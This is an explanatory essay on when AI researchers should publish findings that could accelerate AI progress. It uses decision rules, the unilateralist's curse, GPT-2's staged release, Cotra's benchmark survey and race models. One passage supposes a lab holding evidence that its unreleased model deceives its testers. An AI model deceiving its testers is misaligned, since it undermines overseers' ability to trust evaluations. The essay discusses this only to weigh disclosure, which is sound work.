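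Now suppose the person learns which urn the coin picked. That urn could hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so her probability widens from exactly one half to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. This happens whichever urn it is, so she knew before the toss that learning the urn would leave her less certain what to do. Philosophers and statisticians call this widening dilation. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied the conditions that produce it.

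Something similar could happen to a team that waits. Suppose two countries are equally likely to lead in AI next year. Faster progress would be good if one of them led and bad if the other did, but the team has no idea which country's lead would make it good. The probability p that faster progress is good is therefore exactly 0.5, and publishing is worth 3. A year later the team knows who is ahead, but still not whether that country's lead makes faster progress good. Now p could be anything from 0 to 1 and publishing is worth anything from −6 to 12, so learning who leads has left the team unsure whether to publish.

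How much this matters depends on the decision rule. A person who judges every option by its lowest expected value would refuse the bet once she knew the urn. So before the toss, she would pay up to 1 not to be told. Bradley and Steele think paying to avoid free evidence is irrational. They prefer a permissive rule, much like maximality, which they prove never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence but sometimes allows people to do so.

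The two-country example is artificial, since a team would rarely know the overall odds so precisely and yet know so little about each case. But it suggests a useful test for any news a team wants to wait for. Before waiting, the team should be able to say which results would favour publishing and which would favour withholding. If it can't, the news probably won't help it decide.

### A leading developer's option to pause

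Publishing can also take away someone else's chance to wait. Bostrom imagines that the leading developer has a fully working advanced AI but needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. If its rivals are close behind, it may have to give up its lead to do this work. With more developers near the front, at least one is more likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and it is harder for all of them to agree not to.

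Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and needs six months to finish the control work. If published findings cut its lead by 40 days, it keeps most of that lead but loses the option of finishing the work before its rivals catch up. A single paper will rarely remove that option, though a few together might.

Waiting is unusually valuable at this stage because safety researchers would be learning quickly, as in Bostrom's two-stage model, and because launching would be even harder to reverse than publishing a paper.

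If the team estimates the harm from a lost pause at 2 and subtracts it from B, publishing is worth 10 in the good case and −8 in the bad case. The break-even probability of the good case then rises from 0.33 to 0.44. The harm is smaller if the leader doesn't already have the finding, because publication may then help the leader as much as its rivals.

A developer might not use its lead to pause, or might pause badly. Bostrom warned in 2026 that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. The team therefore needs some idea of how the leading developer would behave before giving this option much weight.

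### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the best-known attempt to keep part of the choice of what to publish open while learning about the risks and benefits. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes staged release as a way to allow time between releases to study larger models.

OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full version, with about 1.5 billion, followed in November. Before releasing the full version, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to it under a legal agreement. They studied whether people believed its text, how extremists might use it, what biases it had and how well software could detect its output.

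In August, OpenAI set a default, a rough date and conditions for reconsidering. It said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this.

OpenAI's partners found evidence for and against releasing the full version of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full version scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May. OpenAI said the small increase since August made it more inclined to release the full model. But the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremist groups could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low for anyone to rely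 on the detector alone.

OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. None of the findings led OpenAI to stop the release. The wait may still have been useful, since the findings could have been worse, but it is hard to tell how bad they would have had to be to change the decision.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was losing control of the choice because others were replicating GPT-2. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. The company Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI cooperated by adopting similar staged releases. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

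The two master's students at Brown University went ahead and released their 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released its own. Training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, according to *OpenGPT-2* by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues. The students had no experience with language models and reused much of the code from Grover. By November, other developers had released even larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release partly to give the field a full test case.

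OpenAI waited because it was worried about misuse. A team worried about acceleration would also have had to hold back the paper OpenAI published in February, because it showed other developers that the approach worked.

### Partial measures for a finding that speeds up AI

A fixed delay is the simplest partial measure for the team's method. If the team publishes after 180 days, there is a one-in-three chance that the method has already leaked. Otherwise, the other labs would have needed another 120 days. Publishing then saves them 80 days on average, so the speed-up falls from 10 days to 3.2.

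A fixed delay with no expected news makes publication less harmful in the bad case, but it also reduces the benefits in the good case. If both shrink by the same proportion, the break-even probability is still one third, so the delay lowers the stakes but doesn't make the decision easier.

Sharing with a trusted group can do better, because it reaches the people who provide most of the direct benefit without reaching those who would speed up AI. Suppose safety researchers account for 2.5 of the direct benefit and ordinary users for the other 1.5. The table assumes the group keeps the method secret.

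| | Direct benefit | Speed-up | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper now | 4 | 10 days | 12 | −6 |
| Full paper after 180 days | 1.3 | 3.2 days | 3.8 | −1.9 |
| Trusted group now, full paper after 180 days | 3 | 3.2 days | 5.5 | −0.2 |
| Trusted group only | 2.5 | 0 days | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Sharing with the group is better than telling nobody in both cases, and the team can still decide about the full paper later. But once safety researchers have the method, publishing it adds less. Publishing after 180 days adds 3 in the good case and subtracts 2.7 in the bad one, so the team should then publish only if p is above about 0.47.

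The group must also be able to keep a secret. If the method leaked at once, the team would get the whole ten-day speed-up. In the bad case, sharing is better than telling nobody only if the chance of such a leak is below about 29%. By Conjecture's calculation, the group can have up to six members if each has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, and up to 34 if each has a 99% chance.

A staged release works well for a model that comes in several sizes, but an idea is harder to divide. The team could announce its result, then publish the method for small models, and finally explain how to apply it to large ones. But other labs might learn where to look from the announcement alone, and a good engineer might work out the last stage from the one before. The team also needs enough time between stages to learn something from each. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that there is no standard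 interval and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

The team could also deposit the paper with a third party, such as a university or a lawyer, with instructions to release it on a set date unless the team gives a reason not to. A dated copy would help prove that the team had the idea first, so a junior member who needs the credit would lose less by waiting. The release date would also make it harder for the team to let a temporary delay become permanent. But safety researchers couldn't use the paper until its release, and another lab could still publish the same method in the meantime.

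## When many people face the same choice

So far the team has decided as if it were the only one with the finding. But other groups may have discovered the same method and face the same question. Any one of them can make the method public, and then the others can no longer keep it secret.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten groups have the finding, and all of them want what is best for the world. A fair reading of the evidence would put p, the probability that faster AI progress is good, at 0.25, which makes publishing worth −1.5. But each group has to estimate p for itself, and is typically off by about 0.1 in either direction. A group publishes if its estimate comes out above one third, and the chance of that is about 20%. The chance that at least one of the ten publishes is:

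**1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89%**

Each group has an 80% chance of deciding correctly, and the finding still probably comes out.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of many people can take a step that affects everyone, the person who overrates it most is the most likely to take it, even if nobody is selfish or biased. Similarly, the highest bid at an auction tends to come from someone who has overestimated the item's value. In the example, the most optimistic of the ten groups will estimate p at about 0.40 on average.

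The problem grows with the number of groups, as the chance of publication rises from 36% with two groups to 67% with five. A team usually has to guess how many others are in its position, but the number could be large. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, and they expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe.

Bostrom and colleagues give a possible example from nuclear physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. This set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it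 may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

### Remedies and when they fail

The groups could share their evidence before deciding. If all ten averaged their estimates of p, the typical error would fall from 0.1 to about 0.03, and the chance of publishing by mistake would fall to 0.4%. But a group with a secret may not know who else has it, and asking around could reveal it. People can also disagree after sharing everything they know, as they often do about whether faster AI is good.

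A group can also correct for the curse on its own. Sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate because they know they will win only if everyone else bids lower. A group can likewise ask what it would think of publishing if all the other groups had considered it and decided against it, since its own decision makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an agent's estimate of the value of acting should be before it acts, measured in units of the typical error. The threshold is zero for a lone agent, 0.54 for each of two agents, and 1 for each of four.

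This correction requires guessing the number of groups, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation. It also assumes that the other groups have the finding. If it is unpublished because nobody else has discovered it, the lack of publication is not evidence against publishing.

The remaining approach is for each group to keep its own opinion but follow a law, an institution or a vote. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, because one person's errors are as likely to favour acting as to oppose it.

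The table compares these approaches for the finding described above and for a second finding that is worth publishing. For the second finding, p is about 0.42 on a fair reading, publishing is worth 1.5, and each group has an 80% chance of recognizing that the finding is worth publishing.

| Who decides | Chance of publishing when it would be a mistake | Chance of publishing when it would be right |
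|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 89% | almost 100% |
| One chosen group | 20% | 80% |
| A majority of at least six | 0.6% | 97% |
| The average of all ten estimates | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| All ten must agree | almost 0% | 11% |

These figures assume that the groups make errors independently. If all ten took their view of AI from the same essay, they would all be right or all be wrong. The chance of mistaken publication would then be 20% in every row, so there would be no curse and voting would not reduce the risk.

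Something close to voting has worked in science. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. Years later, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for that danger.

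Deciding who should vote on publishing a finding that accelerates AI is harder. The people able to make such findings chose to work on AI capabilities, perhaps because they think faster progress is good. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those who can act leaves out anyone who never developed the ability because they thought it should not be used. Including everyone affected would mean polling everyone in the world. Some voters may also plan to publish whatever the result.

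Following the law has a similar weakness, because if each country makes its own rules, the most permissive country decides for everyone. Where no vote or law exists, a group can imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, but the exercise may still restrain a group that knows it is unusually optimistic.

Even a careful group can't do much alone. If one of the ten decides never to publish, the chance that the finding comes out falls only from 89% to 87%.

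### When one group can block a disclosure

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. If publication needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic group decides, and a finding worth publishing has only an 11% chance of being published. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything wept for him. Only one giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld. They also cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

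Under Conjecture's rule, a private project can become public only if everyone working on it agrees, so one person's mistaken objection can keep a useful finding private. If five people each independently have a 20% chance of objecting by mistake, the finding has about a 33% chance of being cleared for release.

When many teams have the same finding, mistaken vetoes do less damage. If ten teams of five each let any member veto publication, at least one team would publish a useful finding 98% of the time, but a finding that should stay secret would come out only 0.3% of the time. These figures hold only if people err independently, which is unrealistic for colleagues who talk every day.

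Sometimes only one lab can publish a finding, such as evidence that its own unreleased model deceives its testers. A rule that lets any one manager block publication is much more dangerous for such findings than for a training trick that several labs are about to discover.

### Unilateral action that turned out well

*The Unilateralist's Curse* acknowledges that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others as examples, and argues that a general principle of conformity would hold back progress. It recommends that people who want to dissuade someone from an act base their argument on the act's specific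 harms.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also say the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting a strong pressure to conform, and that this pressure has weakened in science since the Enlightenment.

The pressures on AI researchers to publish or withhold their work depend on where they work. A university researcher often needs papers to get a job, so it makes sense for them to correct towards caution. At a lab that already requires several approvals, the same correction might only add to an existing bias towards secrecy. If a company publishes to attract staff or embarrass a rival, reminding it of the curse will not help, because its decision doesn't come from misjudging the common good.

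### Cotra's survey

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a senior grant-maker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to pay researchers to measure what language models, and agents built from them, could do in the real world. Before funding the work, she tried to check whether the curse was affecting her own decision.

Cotra expected good measurements of AI capabilities to speed up AI, because they might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, and would help developers see which designs and training methods worked. She thought acceleration was harmful, other things being equal, because the world wasn't ready for very powerful AI. But she expected the benefits of measurement to outweigh this harm. If very powerful systems were close, measurements could convince people of it and let them tie precautions to particular capabilities. Christiano made a similar case for sharing capability information.

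She sent a survey to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, and 30 replied. She tried to include academics, lab staff, policy specialists and people from MIRI. She asked them whether the funding would be positive or negative, leaving aside what else she could do with her time and money.

| Overall view | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
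| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first reactions were more mixed. Sixteen instinctively liked the idea, while 11, or about 37%, felt torn or found it complicated. Twenty-five rated the independence of their views 4 or 5 out of 5.

Nate Soares was among the respondents who had no idea. He worried that tests would give people a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once the tests revealed dangerous capabilities. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said it depended on what the money paid for. Spending $5 million to train frontier models to play many different games seemed bad to him, but he thought projects under $1 million were probably good on balance.

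A forum commenter objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, and she chose the respondents herself. She began her request by saying what she wanted to launch, and because the survey wasn't anonymous, any respondent who hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy had a reason not to oppose it.

The low response rate is less of a problem. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the funding, 25 of the 47 would still have supported it. But the respondents worked in a small field and had read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 strangers. The sample probably included few people who welcome faster AI progress, though such people would have had even less reason to object.

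The survey was a sensible form of voting, since it included informed people who couldn't fund the work themselves. It couldn't settle whether acceleration is good, because someone who thought acceleration harmful could still vote yes if they expected a large enough direct benefit.

### What became of the benchmarks

Cotra went ahead, and Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, that would test agents on work with real consequences. It said it had considered the argument that this would speed up dangerous AI, and it excluded projects whose main aim was to design better agents. Researchers could still improve an agent to get a fair measurement. The call closed in July 2024 after Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants, including $2.9 million to Stanford for a test of hacking skills.

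Another forum critic pointed out that two of the grants, totaling about $1.6 million, went to professors who were also developing agents. One of them had co-founded a company that was building an open-source AI software engineer. Someone replied that paying such people to build benchmarks is fairly safe, because it is easy to check whether they did the job. This person worried that benchmarks speed researchers up by giving them a target, but thought that without these benchmarks they would probably have aimed at other ones.

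In 2025 Coefficient Giving, as the foundation is now called, reported that government institutes in Britain and the United States had used two of the funded benchmarks, Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology research, to test models before release. One model had already matched or beaten human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories.

Cybench did not stay hard for long either. The hardest tasks had taken teams of human experts nearly 25 hours, but according to AI World, Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved all the tasks on its first attempt. Anthropic had already said the benchmark was no longer useful for tracking progress. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models now take only months to master tests meant to challenge them for years.

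So Cotra got some of the benefit she hoped for, but it didn't last long. Whether the 25 supporters were right also depends on how much the benchmarks sped up AI, which is very hard to separate from the effects of everything else the labs were doing.

### One paper or a policy

A researcher can consider the effect of publishing one paper or the effect of everyone in her position following the same policy, and these effects may differ.

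Suppose 2,000 papers each bring AI forward by one hour. Together they bring it forward by 83 days, though every author could call an hour negligible. Whether the papers should have been published also depends on their direct benefits. If each has a direct benefit of 0.1 units, their combined net value is 200 − 83 = 117 even in the bad case, where each day of acceleration does 1 unit of harm. If each has a direct benefit of 0.02 units, their net value in that case is 40 − 83 = −43. An author who rounds a small speed-up down to zero but still counts a small benefit is making an unfair comparison.

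Papers can also overlap. Suppose two teams publish the same method in the same week, and either paper alone would have brought AI forward by ten days. Each team can truthfully say that its paper made no difference, because the other would have had the same effect, but together they brought AI forward by ten days. In the example with ten groups, each has an 87% chance that at least one of the others will publish, so each could probably make the same claim.

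That excuse no longer holds if every group follows the same policy. In the worked example, other labs get the method after 250 days on average. If every group that found it kept quiet, each lab would have to discover it for itself, and the average might rise to 1,250 days. Publishing would then speed things up by 50 days instead of 10.

Suppose someone puts p at 0.4. If the direct benefit is still 4, because most of it comes early, publishing the one paper is worth 1.2, but a policy of publishing such findings is worth −10 per finding. This person could, without contradiction, publish the paper and campaign for a rule against publishing others like it. If the direct benefit also grew fivefold with the longer wait, the break-even probability would stay at one third, and publishing would be better both for the one paper and as a policy.

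Whether to evaluate a single publication or a general policy depends partly on how much influence the decision-maker has. A junior researcher whom nobody will copy is choosing one act, while a conference, a funder, a large lab or a famous team that sets a precedent is choosing a policy. Those choosing a policy also have to consider that a general openness rule may change how much firms invest in research. Some people would evaluate the policy even if nobody copied them. Rule consequentialists, for example, judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them.

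### Races in which rivals can see each other

Benchmarks like those Cotra funded show rivals how capable each other's systems are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models when such knowledge makes a race more dangerous.

Two states compete to develop a powerful technology. Each starts with a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The winner deploys the technology. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that all goes well and a 30% chance of a disaster that hits both states equally.

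For each state, winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 minus a number that measures enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, the rival's safe win is worth 0.1, which is hardly better than a disaster.

The better performer doesn't always win, because research involves luck. How much a lead matters depends on a number m, the decisiveness of the race:

**chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))**

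A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, the race with public capabilities is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that.

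States that learn from public knowledge that they are far apart in the race compete less, because the follower has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. If they learn instead that they are close, they are tempted to cut corners. That temptation is very strong when a tiny lead decides the race, but weak when luck matters a lot, because cutting corners then barely improves the odds of winning.

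In the extreme case, the better performer always wins, as in an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The leader's safety level is then its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, a leader accepts a 50% chance of disaster if it is 0.45 ahead and a 90% chance if it is only 0.09 ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing how many it had. The US Air Force thought the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. By contrast, the Soviet Union publicly proved its lead in space by launching Sputnik in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, rushed to catch up. Both cases fit the model,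 but they are a weak test of it because they were chosen to illustrate it.

For AI, much depends on how decisive the race is. The researchers who developed the model warned in 2023 that hype about rapid progress could make states cut corners, and noted that experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That forecast is no longer reassuring. If AI systems soon speed up their own development, a small lead could grow quickly, making the race more decisive. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that this could open a large gap in capability but doubts that it would let one country dominate the others. If that doubt is justified, losing would be less terrible. In the model, that reduces enmity and leads to safer choices.

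*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes one way that close races could reduce safety. If a lab shares test results before it releases a model, competitors may hurry their own releases and spend less time on safety. One precaution is to report only whether a model passed some high threshold, instead of its detailed scores.

### Publishing a method in a race

Emery-Xu and colleagues model the effects of revealing how capable a state is. Their model holds each state's capability fixed, but publishing a method makes the rival more capable. Their finding that openness is safer in less decisive races therefore doesn't show that publishing methods is safer.

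A published method that helps the follower more than the leader narrows the gap between them, which might raise the risk of disaster. In the model's extreme case above, cutting the leader's advantage from 0.45 to 0.36 raises that risk from 50% to 60%. The effect should be weaker when luck matters more.

A method can also make the race more decisive by reducing the part that luck plays in research. Developers can use the team's finding to see which design changes will work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in a newer model, where two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level, and greater certainty about the technology encourages it. But unlike Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival. If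 the states think it is bad enough, both prefer to pause even when they are level.

The follower's capability also matters. In the model behind *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A paper that helps it catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology.

All these models leave out a great deal. They assume two competitors with fixed budgets, while the AI race has many companies that can raise more money. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

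A lab can often publish what its system can do while keeping the method private. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes testing for dangerous capabilities from techniques for bringing out more of them, which could be sensitive to share. The separation is imperfect, as DeepSeek showed by quickly catching up with o1.

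## Carrying out the decision and checking it

A team can save itself a lot of argument by taking the questions in a sensible order. Some papers are too dangerous to publish whatever anyone thinks about the pace of AI. Others barely affect the pace, so nobody has to decide whether faster progress is good. The steps are:

1. Look for specific misuse, meaning who could do harm with the finding and how.
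2. Estimate the speed-up, s.
3. State a range for p, the probability that faster AI progress is good.
4. List the direct benefits and cross out any that depend on AI arriving sooner.
5. See whether the decision rules agree.
6. Consult others who have the finding.
7. Choose how much to publish, when and to whom.
8. Write down the estimates and the reasons.
9. Set a review date and say what evidence would change the decision.

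Researchers consider misuse first because it can settle the decision alone. The Partnership on AI drafted questions about who might want to misuse the research, whether those people have the skills, money and computing power, and how soon another group would make the same discovery. Researchers also imagine that a year later they regret publishing, then that they regret not publishing, and explain what went wrong in each case. A team that imagines only regretting publication will probably withhold too much.

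The team should use the same range for p on every paper, unless a paper contributes to a kind of progress to which different arguments apply. If the team sets a new range each time, it will be tempted to choose one that suits the paper.

### Three invented papers

Suppose a research institute has three papers ready. Its reviewers think any p from 0.2 to 0.8 is reasonable, and they value a day of acceleration at +0.8 in the good case and −1 in the bad case, as before.

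One paper presents a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can complete week-long engineering projects. A few tasks were removed because they involved breaking into realistic computer networks. Governments and labs could use the results to decide when to take precautions, which gives a direct benefit of 5. But developers could use the benchmark to see which designs work. The reviewers guess that labs responsible for 80% of frontier progress would save 1.5% of their time, and that someone would otherwise build an equally good test in 500 days. The speed-up is 0.8 × 1.5% × 500, or 6 days.

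Another paper describes an interpretability tool that traces an answer back to the parts of the network that produced it. Safety researchers would use it a lot, so the reviewers start with a benefit of 7. They subtract 1 because people might use the tool to find and remove whatever makes a downloadable model refuse dangerous requests. Labs that produce half of frontier progress might also use it to fix faulty models. If that saved them 2% of their time for the 300 days before someone else built something similar, it would speed up frontier progress by 3 days.

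The last paper describes a method that halves the cost of training a large model. At the rates cited earlier for algorithms and computing, one halving equals about 96 days of progress. Labs producing 80% of that progress would adopt the method, which reduces the estimate to 77 days. The gain lasts only until other labs find an equal saving, probably in about a year, so the reviewers count roughly half of it, or 40 days. This last adjustment is crude, so a reader who doubts the 40-day estimate could check it first.

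The claimed direct benefit of the training method is 12. The reviewers find that 9 of this comes from better AI products reaching people sooner, and they cross it out because it is acceleration. The remaining 3 comes from universities and safety researchers being able to afford experiments they can't run now.

| | Direct benefit | Speed-up | Good case | Bad case | Value for p from 0.2 to 0.8 | Break-even p |
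|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | 6 | 3 days | 8.4 | 3 | 4.1 to 7.3 | none |
| Benchmark | 5 | 6 days | 9.8 | −1 | 1.2 to 7.6 | 0.09 |
| Training method | 3 | 40 days | 35 | −37 | −22.6 to 20.6 | 0.51 |

### Where the rules agree

The next table applies the decision rules to the three papers, scoring withholding as zero in both cases.

| Rule | Interpretability tool | Benchmark | Training method |
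|---|---|---|---|
| Publish by default | publish | publish | publish |
| Maximin (best worst case) | publish | withhold | withhold |
| Minimax regret | publish | publish | withhold |
| Expected value with p = 0.5 | publish | publish | withhold |
| Maximality, p from 0.2 to 0.8 | publish | publish | either |
| Bracketing | publish | publish | publish |

The institute should publish the interpretability tool. Its reviewers may disagree strongly about whether faster AI is good, but they don't need to resolve that here.

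Maximin is the only rule under which the authors should not publish the benchmark, and they may be able to satisfy it by changing what they release. Suppose they keep the tasks private and report only whether each model passes a high threshold. Developers then learn less about which designs work, so the speed-up falls to 3 days, while the direct benefit falls only to 4.5. This version is worth 6.9 in the good case and 1.5 in the bad one, so someone who cares only about the worst case can accept it. People who put p above about 0.46 would still prefer the full release.

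Whether to publish the training method depends on the decision rule. Someone who uses bracketing sets the acceleration aside and publishes to benefit the universities and safety researchers, provided that most of them aren't also people whom acceleration might help or harm. Someone who uses maximin withholds the method because publishing could lead to a loss of 37. With p at 0.5, publishing is worth −1, which is tiny compared with the possible gain and loss. If the speed-up were 20 days instead of 40, publishing would be worth +1. Nobody can estimate a speed-up that precisely, so the reviewers shouldn't put much weight on the "withhold" in that row.

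They should choose their rule before they see the figures. Otherwise the person who picks the rule is really picking the outcome.

People who disagree about the rule may still agree to wait. Suppose the institute might learn in the next 30 days whether faster progress from this kind of work is good. Waiting that long reduces the paper's value by about 8%, because other labs are looking for the same saving. If the chance of news is above about 25%, reviewers who intend to publish if no news comes do better by waiting than by publishing now, at every p in the range. Those who intend to withhold if no news comes lose nothing by looking again in 30 days. The disagreement about the rule then matters only if the 30 days pass without news.

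In the meantime, the institute could share the method with a few safety researchers, who would get perhaps 2 of the 3 units of direct benefit. In the bad case, a leak would do 40 units of harm, so sharing is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 5%. Even if each researcher has a 99% chance of keeping the method secret, that limits the group to five.

### Consulting without revealing the finding

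Nobody else has the benchmark, so the authors can ask informed outsiders what they think of releasing it, as Cotra did before funding hers. Asking about the training method is harder, because doing so reveals that a cheaper way to train models exists.

An intermediary could help labs make difficult publication decisions. The Partnership on AI suggested a pool of experts, including security specialists and social scientists, who would advise under strict non-disclosure agreements. If several labs used the same pool, the experts could also tell two labs that they had the same finding, provided both had agreed to this.

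Suppose the institute learns in this way that a company has the same method and will publish it in 60 days. The direct benefit and the speed-up both shrink to about a sixth, so there is much less to gain or lose, but the break-even probability stays at 0.51. If the company has decided to keep the method secret, the institute has a reason to doubt its judgement, and it should compare its estimate of p with the company's before publishing.

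### Records and review dates

The record should be short enough that people actually fill it in. For the training method it might look like this:

| Entry | What the institute writes |
|---|---|
| Speed-up | 40 days, assuming that others need about a year to find an equal saving |
| Range for p | 0.2 to 0.8, as for the other papers |
| Direct benefit | 3, after removing 9 for earlier AI products |
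| Rule | Maximality, which permits either choice; the institute promised its funder a public result, and that breaks the tie |
| Decision | Share with five safety researchers and wait 30 days |
| Evidence for publishing | Labs have neglected savings of this kind, so c is above 0.46 |
| Evidence for withholding | Labs already invest heavily in them, so c is well below 0.46 |
| If nothing changes | Publish on day 30 |

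The figure of 0.46 comes from Christiano's formula. With r at 2, v is 2c − 1, and publishing is worth more than zero when 3 + 40 × (2c − 1) is positive.

To protect authors' credit during a delay, the Partnership on AI proposed publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper's text. The code doesn't reveal the paper, but once the paper is public, anyone can check that the two match, which proves that the authors had the paper when they published the code. Authors could also tell a conference when submitting that they might want a delay, and ask the reviewers for their opinion. If the conference accepted the paper, they would request a fixed publication date and enter the paper in a log of delayed publications, which they could show to employers.

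The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommended keeping a record of papers that reviewers had rejected as too risky, listing each paper's subfield and its authors' institution. Outsiders could then see whether reviewers were treating some institutions more harshly than others.

The record also lets an institute check some of its guesses. It can see how long other labs take to find a method it withheld, or who adopts a method it published and how much they save. After ten or twenty decisions, it should know whether it tends to guess too high or too low on these questions, but it will probably never find out whether its range for p was right.

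### How review began

After OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, several groups tried to work out how AI researchers should review risky papers. Leibowicz and colleagues report that guests at a Partnership on AI dinner that March thought withholding a paper might only delay similar research by a few months or years, so reviewers should ask what people could do with the extra time. Many guests also thought it easier to prevent harm when planning a project than after finishing it. For example, an institute that would never publish a cheaper training method could decide not to develop one.

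The Partnership on AI later issued a white paper with six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. In accompanying guidance, it supports internal review but warns that researchers could avoid the process if it is slow. It suggests a quick route for low-risk papers so that reviewers can concentrate on the others. It also lists ways an organisation's caution can fail when others don't coordinate with it. For example, a competitor might launch a similar system during a delay, or a student might reconstruct a whole system from the parts its developers considered safe to publish.

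This guidance mainly covers misuse, accidents and harm to particular groups. It helps with screening and choosing how to release a paper, but it helps much less when the paper's only danger is that ordinary labs will find it useful.

### What leading laboratories do now

The best-documented recent case of stricter paper review is Google DeepMind's, and the lab's reasons appear to be mostly commercial. In April 2025, seven current and former DeepMind scientists described the stricter vetting to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which draws on the same report, adds that it applied to papers that might interest competitors. The lab imposed six-month embargoes and blocked some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

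Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than rivals', as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A paper showing that Gemini lost to a rival would hardly speed up AI, so a worry about acceleration can't explain holding it back. The motive for withholding the work on OpenAI's weaknesses is less clear. A short delay could have given OpenAI time to fix them, but DeepMind may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel.

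If v is negative, a commercial embargo may still do some good by slowing other labs down. But a company with commercial motives will tend to release a finding once the finding no longer gives it an advantage, which may be a bad time for everyone else.

Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that approves model releases, which is a separate decision from whether to publish a paper.

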